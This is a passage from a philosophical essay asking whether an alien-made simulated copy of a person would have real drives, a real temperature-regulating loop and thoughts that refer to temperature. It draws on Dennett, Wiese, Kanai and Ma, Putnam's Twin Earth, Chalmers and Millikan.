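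Dennett thought this difference might explain why people doubt that a computer could care about anything. He thought the problem was the computer's "internal economy", which contains no risks or opportunities, and that silicon itself might be as good a material for caring as any other.

Dennett later reviewed *Incomplete Nature*, a 2011 book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. According to *Romantic science or something missing* (2014), Dennett wrote in the review that Deacon had moved him towards a "Romantic" camp, which suspects that describing organisms as machines leaves something out. The book can't have started the change, since Dennett had described competing neurons three years before it appeared. In a 2013 talk quoted in *A brain of warring neurons* (2013), he described neurons as agents that form alliances and must be "properly rewarded". In a second talk that year, *If brains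 are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, he compared computers to communist economies and brains to capitalist ones.

*Dennett recants* (2017) takes the change to imply that computation alone can't produce consciousness. Dennett's own statement doesn't go that far. The 2008 essay says that controlling an animal's behaviour intelligently is still a computational process, and the title of his second talk presupposes that brains may be computers of some kind.

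Demski found Dennett's argument baffling because programmers can simulate competition. For decades they have used genetic algorithms, which keep a population of possible solutions to a problem, discard the worst and combine the best. A programmer could similarly give each simulated neuron an energy budget and delete those that run out. This reply seems right if competition matters because it makes a brain more intelligent or its emotions more changeable. It is less convincing if competition matters because the parts really risk destruction, since deleting a simulated neuron breaks no part of the computer.

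Demski also doubts that real neurons die when they are idle. Gizmodo's *Is it time to move past the idea that our brain is like a computer?* quotes Dennett describing "unemployed" neurons that lose their supply of signalling chemicals, then lose their receptors, and then die. This fits a developing brain fairly well, because many young neurons die when they don't get enough growth factors from the cells they connect to. Most neurons in an adult brain survive long periods of little activity, since blood vessels and glia keep supplying them. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, an idle neuron is in danger because it has more fuel than it can use, which is nearly the opposite of the reason Dennett gives.

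### Energy and mortal computation

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues more generally that all real information processing requires energy, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on its materials. He concludes that information processing depends on materials too, and that the same mind could not run on just any material. He admits that this isn't a strict proof, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C in any important way.

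A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, or 25 million times as much. Simulating the brain's molecules would take far more energy. Cao points out that simulating even a fraction of a millisecond of two proteins interacting requires a huge amount of computation.

These figures show that an animal with such a computer for a brain would starve, which is a good reason why evolution never produced one. But they don't show that the computer would think or feel differently if someone else supplied its electricity, as the aliens do. Thagard's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a copy would be easy to build than against the claim that it would have the original's drives.

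Energy is also why the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became interested in "mortal computation". Engineers use a lot of power to make every chip behave identically, so that any program can run on any chip. In a 2022 paper, Hinton suggested giving this up and letting cheap, low-power chips each learn to work with their own quirks and faults. What one chip learned would depend on those quirks, so it would not work on another chip and would be lost when the first one failed. A second chip could still learn from the first by imitating its answers.

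If the simulated person's mind had developed on a chip like this, the aliens could no longer save her and load her onto another machine. She would depend on one piece of hardware, as the original depends on one brain. But she wouldn't look after it, because nothing in Hinton's proposal makes a program protect its chip. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston connect the idea with the free energy principle. They describe systems that perceive and learn as part of keeping themselves existing, which would give the program a reason to keep its chip cool. That comes close to Sahil's integration, but it gives up the separation of program and machine that made copying her possible.

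### Critics of the fine-grained view

*Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts much of Godfrey-Smith's reasoning but argues that some machines already meet his conditions. The paper identifies these as the scale of a cell's activities, their context and their randomness. Its main example is the Brownian computer, in which the random jostling of molecules moves a calculation back and forth through its steps, with a slight bias towards finishing. If this jostling is what matters, an AI running on such a computer would be a candidate for sentience.

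Godfrey-Smith could accept this, since he allows that people might one day create living activity artificially, though by a different route from today's AI. He could also reply that a molecular storm is not enough by itself. His list of what living systems do includes maintaining themselves and controlling their boundaries, and a Brownian computer that adds up numbers does neither. If the aliens used one as the host computer, the simulated person would have a real molecular storm underlying her thoughts, but it would have no more to do with keeping her warm than the silicon did.

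Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that all three steps in Godfrey-Smith's account fail: from physics to life, from life to simple cognition, and from there to experience. The argument rests largely on what metabolism is like and how it divides into modules, parts that do their jobs largely independently of one another. The reactions that begin to break down sugar, for instance, are much the same in yeast as in a neuron, and yeast presumably feels nothing. If metabolism is modular, engineers might also replace one module without disturbing the rest. Adenosine and nitric oxide suggest that the modules are not fully separate, but neither example shows how a metabolism could produce a feeling.

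Another criticism starts from the fact that organisms keep functioning while their parts constantly change. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who makes this point and compares an organism to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape as air moves through it. This suggests that a person's drives depend on patterns coarser than any particular arrangement of molecules, and that a different material might carry those patterns. Cao agrees that a description at this middle level would be valuable, but she is less confident that any such description both captures the mind and fits anything other than living tissue.

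## Does a simulated quantity do the causal work of the real one?

The aliens' simulation could include every molecule of adenosine and nitric oxide, but all of them would be simulated. The dispute about whether this matters usually starts with simulated weather. In 1980, Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

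The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter replied in 1981 that whether the simulated storm wets anyone depends on where you look from. It wets nobody in the computer room, but it does wet any people in the simulation. Chalmers took up this reply in a 2022 book on virtual worlds. Hofstadter's reply suggests that the simulated blanket warms the simulated person, and that it doesn't matter that the blanket would be no use to the aliens.

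Seth objects that the reply assumes what it is supposed to show. Simulated people can feel wet only if they can feel, and anyone who doubts that computation is enough for experience will doubt that they can. Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, raises another problem. A simulated storm may count as a storm only from inside the simulation, but whether someone is conscious can't depend on whether the observer is inside or outside. If the simulated person feels cold, that is as true for the aliens as it is for her.

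Both objections concern experience, which a regulatory loop doesn't need, so they don't count against the claim that the simulated person has such a loop. Someone might still doubt that a simulated loop really regulates anything. Wiese uses chess and rain to draw much the same contrast as the one between subtraction and warmth. Two simulated characters can play a real game of chess, and somebody outside the simulation could play the winner, whereas simulated rain isn't real rain. Keeping a quantity within limits seems more like chess, because it consists of one thing responding to another. Keeping warm seems more like rain. The temperature loop is supposed to do both, so whether a simulated one really regulates anything depends partly on what temperature is.

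### What kind of quantity temperature is

In a gas, temperature depends on how fast the molecules move. The average kinetic energy of a molecule as it moves from place to place is

(3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 37 °C, or about 310 kelvins, this comes to 6.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 36 °C it is about 0.3 per cent less.

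However, temperature isn't the same thing as molecular motion. The light inside a hot oven has a temperature, although light contains no molecules. In some crystals, the magnetic directions of the atomic nuclei can briefly have a different temperature from the vibrations of the same crystal. Physicists cover all these cases with a more general definition,

1/T = dS/dE,

which says how much a system's entropy, S, rises when it gains a little energy, E, at a fixed volume. (Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are open to the system.) It follows that when two systems can exchange heat, energy flows from the hotter to the colder until their temperatures match. This is why a thermometer can measure the temperature of such different things.

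Under this definition, gases, light and magnets can all have a temperature, and they can exchange heat with anything else that has one. The defender of the copy might argue that a simulation can have a temperature too. Simulated temperature does for simulated things what temperature does for real ones, but a hot simulated room can't warm anything outside the simulation, whereas a hot gas can warm a cold crystal. A thermometer on the host computer might read 60 °C on both the mildest simulated night and the coldest.

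The difference between a simulated quantity and the real one is clearest in a program that stores body temperature as a whole number. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 37 is 100101, so the computer can raise the simulated temperature by one degree by changing a single digit. A real adult body needs about 240,000 joules to warm by one degree. A real body also gives off heat when it cools, while the computer uses a little energy to write the lower number, just as it does to write the higher one.

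The aliens' program, by contrast, tracks simulated molecules and doesn't need to store a temperature. The temperature has to be calculated from the molecules' speeds, as chemists do in molecular simulations today. To cool the simulated person from 37 °C to 36 °C, the aliens would have to slow her molecules by about 0.16 per cent, and repeat this a few times while the molecules settled. Her simulated temperature therefore depends on simulated motion just as the original's temperature depends on real motion, although nothing in the host computer has to move at those speeds.

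When a cell splits a molecule of ATP, it gets about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, enough to drive a pump in its membrane through one cycle. In the simulation, splitting simulated ATP drives a simulated pump, but it releases no energy that the host computer can use. The computer draws power to simulate both the splitting of ATP and its remaking. Lerchner similarly points out that a graphics processor could simulate photosynthesis accurately without producing any glucose.

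### Changing the simulated temperature

These examples suggest that we should separate a simulated quantity's effects inside the simulation from its effects outside it. Inside, simulated cold causes simulated shivering, which produces simulated warmth. Heating a real thermometer or powering a real motor would be an effect outside. The aliens could connect the simulated temperature to a heater in their own room, so that a simulated chill made the room warmer. But the heat would come from the heater's power supply, and the simulation would provide only a signal.

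We can test whether the relations inside a simulation are causal. If one thing causes another, then changing the first while holding other influences fixed should change the second. So we can lower the simulated person's temperature and see whether she shivers.

| What somebody changes | Simulated shivering | Thermometer on the host computer |
|---|---|---|
| Her simulated body temperature, from 37 °C to 36 °C | Increases | Barely moves |
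| The host computer's temperature, from 60 °C to 80 °C | Stays the same | Rises by 20 °C |
| The temperature shown on the aliens' screen | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Changing her simulated temperature changes what her simulated muscles do next. If the temperature were only a label that the aliens put on her, changing it would make no more difference than changing the display on the screen. In a recording of the same night, changing the recorded temperature would not affect what the muscles do, and neither would opening a window.

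The test supports the claim that the simulation contains a regulatory loop, because something in the host computer responds to disturbances and corrects them. It doesn't show that the corrected quantity is a temperature in the physicist's sense.

Lerchner would deny that even the first result shows simulated temperature causing anything. He distinguishes a computer's physical states from what they stand for. In a simulation of pain, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of any pain, and it would switch the same way if the voltage stood for nothing.

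This is true of the gate, but a neuron also fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. If such an explanation were enough to show that simulated temperature causes nothing, it would threaten to show the same about the original's feeling of cold. Lerchner avoids this result by holding that experience consists of certain physical processes in the organism, so it can have their effects. The defender can give the same kind of answer about the loop. The simulated temperature consists of physical states of the host computer's memory, and changing those states changes what the computer does.

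### Whether anything can compute anything

This answer assumes that we can say which states of the host computer make up the simulated temperature. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who did much to establish functionalism, argued in 1988 that such claims are too easy to make. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same state twice, so we could call its state at one o'clock "cold", at two "shivering" and at three "warm". Under those labels, the rock has gone through the steps of the temperature loop. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) uses a version of this argument against computational functionalism. It argues that if the right computation is enough for consciousness and a rock can carry out any computation, then rocks are conscious.

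Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it never entered. Our labels for the rock don't specify what would have happened if it had been "shivering" at one o'clock. But Chalmers found that this requirement was too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any simple computation without inputs. Each setting of the dial provides another series of states to label.

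He therefore required the states to have parts, as in the account of functional organisation he uses in his argument about qualia. In his "combinatorial-state automaton", the state of the whole system is a list of items, which might include skin temperature, a nerve signal and the tension in a muscle, and each item has its own part of the physical system. Even 30 parts, each either on or off, could combine in more than a billion ways, and the system would need to respond correctly to every one. An ordinary rock could not meet this requirement, but a computer can because engineers built it to respond correctly to any contents of its memory.

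*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) makes this idea more precise using causal abstraction, which compares a detailed description of a system with a simpler one. Suppose we slow the molecules in the simulated body, let the simulation run, and work out how much the body shivers. We could instead lower T in the simple temperature equation and calculate the shivering directly. If both methods give the same result whatever we change, the equation is a causal abstraction of the simulation. We still have to decide which translations between the two descriptions to allow, and the paper argues that the answer is closely connected to what the states represent.

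Bishop and Nasuto think the choice always depends on an observer. Their example, from Spencer and colleagues, is a circuit with two inputs that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the circuit computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same circuit computes "or". Bishop and Nasuto accept that larger systems allow fewer readings, but say the reading still depends on the observer.

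The example shows that the names of the states are up to us, but not that the circuit's responses are, because changing an input produces the same output voltage under both readings. The temperature loop depends on responses of this kind. If the aliens swapped their words for "hot" and "cold", the simulated person's muscles would still react to the same memory states.

### Wiese on memory and processors

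Wiese accepts that a computer could carry out the same computations as a conscious brain, but doubts that this would make it conscious. He assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms and asks what else a machine might need.

Like Seth, he draws on Friston's free energy principle, which applies to systems that stay distinct from their surroundings. We can divide such a system and its surroundings into internal states, external states and the boundary between them. For the woman in bed, the internal states might be in her brain and the external ones in the room, while the boundary includes what she senses and how she acts.

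According to the principle, we can describe the internal states of a lasting system physically, or computationally, as estimates of what lies beyond its boundary that the system keeps improving. The physical description determines the computational one, but not the other way round, because many different physical processes can carry out the same computations. A brain and a computer could therefore match computationally and differ physically.

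Wiese's criterion is that in a conscious organism, the physical process itself gives rise to the computations that go with consciousness. He draws four conditions from this, which ordinary computers fail to meet even when they run the right program. He then asks which of these conditions a conscious machine would have to meet.

| Condition | What it requires | Wiese's view of it for machines |
|---|---|---|
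| Implementation | The hardware strongly shapes the computation, as an instrument shapes the sound of a chord | Not a good test, since computers may meet a weak version of it |
| Energy | The computation costs little energy compared with current computers | Useful in evolution, but no reason to think consciousness needs it |
| Existence | The computation helps to keep the system in existence | Possibly too strong |
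| Causal flow | The physical parts affect each other in the same pattern as the states in the computation | A plausible requirement |

Meeting the existence condition is close to having a real stake. Wiese hesitates to require it, partly because that would rule out our being conscious beings in a simulation, a possibility he thinks we have to take seriously.

The causal-flow condition concerns how the parts of a machine affect each other. In the bedroom, cold skin acts directly on its nerve endings. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, which keeps the processor separate from the memory, where one set of numbers represents the skin and another represents the nerve endings. To simulate the effect of the cold, the processor fetches the numbers for the skin, calculates what the nerve endings should do and writes the result back to memory. The numbers for the skin never act directly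 on the numbers for the nerve endings. The processor also comes between the simulated nerves and brain, and between the simulated skin and blanket.

Wiese thinks this might matter because a real brain could be separated from its surroundings. A skilled enough surgeon could take a person's brain out of her body, keep it alive in a vat and later connect it to another body. Nobody could do this with the part of the computer that simulates her brain, since the same processor also simulates the bedroom. The aliens could copy the program into a robot, but they would leave the original hardware behind. Wiese admits he has no decisive reply to someone who thinks copying the program is enough.

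It's hard to see why being removable should make something conscious. Doctors have judged it too dangerous to separate some twins joined at the head, but nobody doubts that both twins can feel cold. Wiese could answer that a surgeon could, in principle, move the joined brains together without changing their structure. That would preserve his distinction without explaining what it has to do with feeling.

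Wiese's condition can't be necessary for a regulatory loop, because many household thermostats keep a house warm without meeting it. These thermostats contain a small computer that stores the room temperature and the temperature the owner has chosen. The two numbers never act on each other directly, because a processor compares them.

The condition also concerns how a machine is organised, not whether it is made of silicon. Chalmers's robot, with a chip in place of each neuron, could meet it. So might a neuromorphic computer, in which artificial neurons have their own circuits and send signals to each other. To meet it for the whole simulated person, the aliens would also need circuits for her skin, blanket and air, connected in the right pattern.

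On this view, the same program might produce a feeling of cold on one machine and no feeling on another. If the aliens moved the simulated person from an ordinary computer to a neuromorphic one, she might start to feel cold for the first time without noticing any change. Chalmers would find this as hard to believe as the dancing qualia in his thought experiment.

### Mechanisms and mapmakers

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that a simulation could be conscious. They agree that calling something a simulation of a brain doesn't make it conscious. On their view, the computation must belong to the computer itself, which means that the computation's states must affect how the computer behaves when somebody interferes with it.

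They illustrate this with a system with two parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, or the opposite value if the input is 1. An outside observer sees only x, and four machines could produce what the observer sees.

| Machine | When it gives the right output | What happens if we try to hold y fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two memory cells that update each other | For any input | We can hold one cell fixed |
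| A one-way circuit with new parts for each step | For any input, up to a set number of steps | We have to hold a different part at each step |
| A table listing the output for every possible input | For any input | No part does the work of y |
| A recording of one run | Only for the input in that run | No part does the work of y |

The memory cells have the original system's internal organisation, while the table of outputs matches only its behaviour. Kanai and Ma allow the cells to be ordinary ones synchronised by a clock, so unlike Wiese, they don't require the stored states to act on each other directly. They leave open whether an ordinary computer running a brain simulation would have the right organisation overall.

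Kanai and Ma also prove that if consciousness depends only on this internal organisation, any system with the same organisation is conscious too. They say the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it shows that "it's only a simulation" isn't an argument by itself, because a critic has to say what the simulation lacks. A critic can answer that it lacks the right physical processes. Kanai and Ma allow for this answer and don't claim to have refuted it.

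Lerchner raises a more basic objection, that a computer has no computational states of its own. He imagines a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. Someone could read the series as a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. He accepts that a circuit can settle into stable voltages by itself, but argues that treating them as symbols takes a "mapmaker", a conscious being who decides what counts as the same symbol. He concludes that computation can't produce consciousness, because it depends on someone who is already conscious.

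Bishop and Nasuto quote Kanai's reply: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." This seems right about the regulatory loop. Suppose the aliens die out and nobody is left who understands their code. If a stray particle then disturbs the memory and slightly lowers the simulated person's temperature, the computer will still simulate the shivering that brings it back up. The circularity Lerchner describes arises only if we assume that consciousness depends on the meanings people give to the computer's states, a view Kanai and Ma reject as firmly as Lerchner does.

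One of Bishop and Nasuto's two answers to Kanai is that "the right organisation" describes a type of system, and types are abstract, so we still need a mapmaker to decide which systems belong to the type. But their own view also relies on types. They say a real storm is a storm because it is the relevant physical process, but no two storms consist of the same air or follow the same path. We call them storms because they are processes of the same type. "Living system" is a type as well, and Bishop and Nasuto don't think that being alive depends on an observer.

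Their other answer is more convincing. Two systems could share a pattern of causes and effects but differ physically, and the difference might matter. They think consciousness requires a body kept going by its metabolism, so a simulation of that metabolism would leave out what is essential. This is a version of the living-body view and needs the same support. It gives no reason to deny that the simulation regulates something.

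Bishop and Nasuto also discuss a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues built, which was controlled by living rat neurons grown on electrodes. The neurons had a real temperature and used real ATP, but the robot showed no sign of acting for itself. Bishop and Nasuto think this is because the neurons no longer belonged to a self-maintaining body. A simpler explanation is that a small culture of neurons has little of a brain's structure, so the experiment is weak evidence about metabolism. Still, the robot is a useful comparison to the simulated person, who regulates a simulated temperature. The robot's neurons had a real temperature, but its movements did nothing to regulate it. Replacing simulated quantities with real ones would therefore not be enough to give a machine a drive to survive.

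Lerchner's melody example does leave a problem for the defender of the copy. An economist could use the one-number temperature loop as a crude model of a central bank that keeps inflation near 3.7 per cent, and the same program would pass the same tests. The tests therefore show that the computer regulates something, but not that it regulates temperature rather than inflation.

The aliens' simulation is much harder to reinterpret, because an economist would have to find something in the economy to match the simulated ice on the window, the sweat on the simulated person's skin and every molecule in the room. Even so, no single state of the computer's memory is a temperature by itself. If the simulated person has something that deserves to be called a temperature, it must be because of how that thing relates to the rest of her simulated world, or because the aliens copied it from a real bedroom.

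## What the simulated person's thoughts about temperature refer to

The simulated person uses the word "temperature" and has thoughts that she would express with it, whether or not anything in the host computer counts as a temperature. Sahil says these thoughts are about the simulated room and, because of the copying, not about the machine she depends on. Many theories of reference imply that a change of surroundings can change what a person is thinking about. It is less clear that the change would happen as soon as the aliens start the simulation, or that it would matter to her survival.

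### Water on Twin Earth

Externalism about content is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam (1975) gives the best-known argument for it in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H2O that tastes like water and quenches thirst as well.

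In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines an ordinary speaker from each planet who are exact duplicates in their feelings and in what they say to themselves. (The example ignores the water in their bodies.) He argues that the speaker on Earth still meant H2O by "water" and the speaker on Twin Earth meant XYZ. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover anything that is the same liquid as what's in the glass, and scientists may take a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid. The two speakers therefore meant different things, although nothing in their heads was different.

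"Temperature" may well work the same way. Anders Celsius proposed his scale in 1742, about a century before physicists began to define temperature in terms of heat and entropy. People who read his thermometers were still referring to temperature, because they meant whatever the thermometers measured.

In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a person's thoughts also depend on how other people use words. He imagines a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. His belief would have been true there, so it must have been a different belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a real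 example. British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, so a Briton and an American who can't tell the plants apart may both praise "chicory" but be praising different plants.

The encyclopedia also lists about a dozen philosophers who reject these arguments for externalism, including Searle. If they are right, the copy's thoughts have the same content as the original's, whatever surrounds her. Sahil's objection about reference depends on externalism or something close to it.

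### A life spent inside a simulation

Putnam returned to the subject in 1981 with a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that produces all its experiences. He compares its words to a line an ant traces in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him. Similarly, the brain has never come across a real vat the way we do, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats. At most it refers to whatever in the computer produces its experiences of vats. Putnam concludes that if the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.

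A woman who has lived in the aliens' simulation since birth means simulated temperature when she says "temperature", because her nerves and thermometers have only ever responded to that. She may therefore be right when she says that her bedroom is at 16 °C. If the aliens replied that there is no bedroom and nothing in it at 16 °C, they would be talking about a different quantity.

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees that such a person's beliefs would mostly be true, but he doesn't think Putnam's argument is enough to show it. Putnam relies on the idea that words refer to the things that cause us to use them, which isn't always true. Chemists once explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston. They had plenty of contact with burning things, but "phlogiston" referred to nothing. A critic could say that "temperature" in a simulation also refers to nothing.

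Chalmers instead asks what we should believe if we found out that we had always lived in a simulation. He compares this with physicists discovering that electrons and quarks rest on a deeper level of computation. We would still believe that there are tables, but conclude that they are ultimately made of bits. It would not matter what carried out the computation, or whether somebody had built it to simulate a world. Chalmers argues that people who learned that they had always lived in a simulation should likewise keep their beliefs about blankets and cold nights, and add a surprising belief about what blankets are made of.

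In Chalmers's main example, a simulation provides experiences to a mind outside it, but the aliens' computer simulates the brain as well as the bedroom. Chalmers says the conclusion still holds in this case if computation is enough for a mind. If it isn't, the simulation contains nobody who could be right or wrong about the temperature.

Other philosophers disagree about how much such a person would get right. Hubert Dreyfus accepted that most of her beliefs would be true but thought she would be wrong about causes, such as her belief that the sun warms things. Chalmers replies that the simulated sun does cause simulated warmth, because real causes in the computer underlie both. The earlier test of changing the simulated temperature and watching for shivering supports him. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), Chalmers responds to two other critics, Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke,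 who deny that the objects in a simulation would be real. Horgan thinks that a word such as "space" can refer only to something that meets certain conditions, and that nothing in a simulation meets them. Someone could say the same about temperature, since simulated temperature cannot warm a thermometer outside the simulation. For the woman born in the simulation, "temperature" would then refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" does, but she would still get up to close the window.

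Chalmers thinks that "hair" and "Tucson" refer to different things inside and outside a simulation, but that "friend", "action", "cause" and "computer" do not, because their meaning doesn't depend on samples of any particular stuff. If so, a woman who had spent her life in the simulation could think "a computer is running me, and it might break" and mean what the aliens would mean. Her meaning would differ from theirs only for words like "silicon" or, perhaps, "temperature".

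### A copy made a moment ago

The aliens in Sahil's thought experiment made the simulated person only a moment ago, and she remembers a life among real thermometers and cold baths.

Chalmers discusses two cases that resemble hers and reaches opposite conclusions about them. In the first, somebody connects him to a simulation without his knowledge after a lifetime outside it, and he seems to fly to Las Vegas and gamble in a casino. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because "Las Vegas" still refers to the city he knew about before, and he is in a laboratory in Tucson. In the second, somebody has recently created him, with all his memories, and the simulated world. He is mostly right about his present surroundings and wrong about the past, because he had no earlier life for his words to refer to.

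The aliens' copy has something in common with each case. She is new, like the man in the second case, but her memories come from a real life through the scan. If the original had grown up in a warmer house, the copy would remember a warmer house. If this connection is enough to fix what her words refer to, she is still thinking about real temperature when she pulls up her blanket, and she is wrong about almost everything in the room. Otherwise, she is right about the blanket but wrong about her childhood.

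Philosophers have discussed the first possibility under the name "slow switching". Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* traces the examples to a 1988 paper by Burge. In one example, somebody moves Oscar, an ordinary man from Earth, to Twin Earth without his noticing. According to PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching*, the usual intuition is that his word "water" still refers to H2O immediately after the move, and externalists often say that it comes to refer to XYZ over time. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports Peter Ludlow's view that, if externalists are right, such shifts can happen whenever people move between groups that use words differently. For example, an American who settles in London may at first use "chicory" to mean what Americans mean by it, and only later mean what her greengrocer does.

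If this is right, Sahil and the commenter who defends the copy are both wrong to assume that the copy's thoughts are about simulated temperature from the start. On her first night, she is probably still thinking about real temperature, and the host computer has a real temperature. If the aliens telephone her that night and tell her that the computer running her is at 98 °C, she can understand them exactly as they mean it. A woman born in the simulation would first have to learn that the aliens use "temperature" for a quantity she has never come across. The new copy is therefore better able to think about the danger, but this doesn't help her until the aliens tell her about it.

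It is hard to say when the copy's words would change what they refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains that some philosophers think Oscar loses his old concept of water, while others think he keeps it for his memories and adds a new one. It quotes Jane Heal, who observes that a few days after the move, Oscar would explain what he meant by "water" by pointing to a mixture of things, such as the water he skated on last winter and the liquid now in his glass. Heal suggests that the change happens once samples from the new place have become his standard for judging what else counts as water. Sanford Goldberg suggests that we should normally interpret people by their present surroundings, but that a very recent move is a reason to make an exception.

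Comparisons between the present and the past are especially hard to interpret. Suppose that a month after the scan, the copy says, "It's 16 °C in here tonight, but last January it was 12." For the comparison to make sense, both numbers must refer to the same quantity. We could start with tonight's room and conclude that she means simulated temperature both times, or start with last January and conclude that she means real temperature both times. Heal discusses a similar remark about water and finds no obvious reason to prefer one reading to the other. She thinks the better reading may depend on why we are interpreting the speaker.

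The switch could also be slower for the copy than for Oscar. Oscar arrives among people who have always called XYZ "water", and he can pick up the meaning from them. If the aliens copied the whole Earth, everyone the copy meets is as new to the simulation as she is, including the physicists she would defer to about temperature. The meaning of "temperature" would have to change for all of them together, as samples from the simulation replaced remembered ones. Children born after the scan would be the first people to mean simulated temperature all along.

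### Swampman and the copied heart

Some philosophers think that a newly made duplicate has no thoughts about anything. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands beside it. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into a perfect replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it.

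The copy has a better claim to be thinking about temperature than Davidson's Swampman would, since Swampman resembles Davidson only by accident. She never learned the word "temperature" herself, but people often rely on others for what their words refer to. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but he thinks his word "elm" still refers to elms. The copy could depend on the original in a similar way.

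Ruth Millikan's theory makes history matter even more. She holds that hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helps explain why hearts exist now. What a signal inside an organism represents depends on history in much the same way. Feeling cold represents a cold body because it led our ancestors to warmth when their bodies were cold, often enough to help them survive. In 1984, she accepted the consequence that a person's accidental double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it would have the wrong history.

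On this theory, whether the copy has drives depends on whether a scan passes on functions. Millikan defines copying broadly: roughly, one thing is a copy of another if they share some feature and a difference in the original would have led to a matching difference in the copy. The aliens' scan and a photocopier both meet this condition. It doesn't matter that the scanner also copies moles and dust, since a monk who copies out a recipe without reading it has still produced a recipe.

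But a copy doesn't always inherit the function of the original. A plaster cast of a heart copies its shape but isn't for pumping blood, because it lacks the features that enabled hearts to pump. The simulated heart is a doubtful case, because the simulation copies how a heart's parts affect each other but leaves out the muscle. There is a stronger case that the copy's feeling of cold (or the state that stands in its place) has inherited its function, because the original feeling got the blanket pulled up mainly through the way signals led to movements, which the simulation includes.

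If feelings keep their functions in the simulation, the simulated person's feeling of cold would have the job of signalling that a living body is cold, since that is what helped her ancestors. She has no living body, so the signal would always be wrong, like the signal that makes a frog snap at a lead pellet as if it were a fly. Her drives would be real, but they would be directed at a body she no longer has.

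Later generations might be different. If people in the simulation survived for thousands of years by keeping their simulated temperature up, their descendants' feelings of cold would come to have the function of keeping that temperature up. For those feelings to concern the host computer, its temperature would have to affect which people left descendants. This could happen if the aliens ran many simulations and started new ones only from those whose inhabitants had somehow kept their computers cool.

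Many philosophers deny that an accidental double like Swampman would have no fears, and they take the case as a reason to doubt theories like Millikan's. Millikan has replied that such theories are about what actual minds are, and that intuitions about imaginary creatures are a poor test of them. The objection matters less for the copy because, unlike Swampman, she has a history.

### The content that duplicates share

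The cases so far differ in what the word "temperature" refers to, but not in what the people do.

| Who is lying in bed | What "temperature" refers to, on the externalist views above | What happens when the room gets cold |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Temperature | She pulls up the blanket |
| Her copy, on the first night | Probably still temperature | She pulls up the simulated blanket |
| Her copy, many years later | Probably simulated temperature | She pulls up the simulated blanket |
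| A woman born in the simulation | Simulated temperature | She pulls up the simulated blanket |
| An accidental double of the original, in a real bed | Nothing, according to Davidson | She pulls up the blanket |

Some philosophers explain the similarity by a second kind of content, called narrow content, which duplicates share whatever their surroundings. On one account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Chalmers, the narrow content of a concept is a function. It takes an environment and gives what the concept refers to there. For Putnam's example,

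f(Earth) = H2O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The function for "temperature" would give temperature as the referent for a life spent in the real bedroom, and simulated temperature for a life spent in the simulation. The original and her copy share this function, even if it gives them different results. For both, "this room is cold" means roughly that the room around me has a lot of whatever usually makes me shiver and reach for blankets.

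That seems enough to explain what the two women do. We can say that the copy reached for the blanket because she felt cold and expected the thing at her feet to help. The same explanation works for the original, and we can give it without first deciding what either woman's thoughts refer to.

Putnam doubted explanations of this kind. He distinguished narrow psychological states, which require nothing to exist except the thinker, from wide ones such as jealousy. If one person is jealous of another, both must exist. He thought that restricting psychology to narrow states would be worthwhile only if they largely determined each other, and that three centuries of failure suggested they didn't. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne are also pessimistic about narrow content in their 2018 book. But the defender of the copy doesn't need it. The two women's brains respond to the signals they receive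 and not to the signals' distant causes, so the same signals will produce the same movements whether or not we call anything the women share "content".

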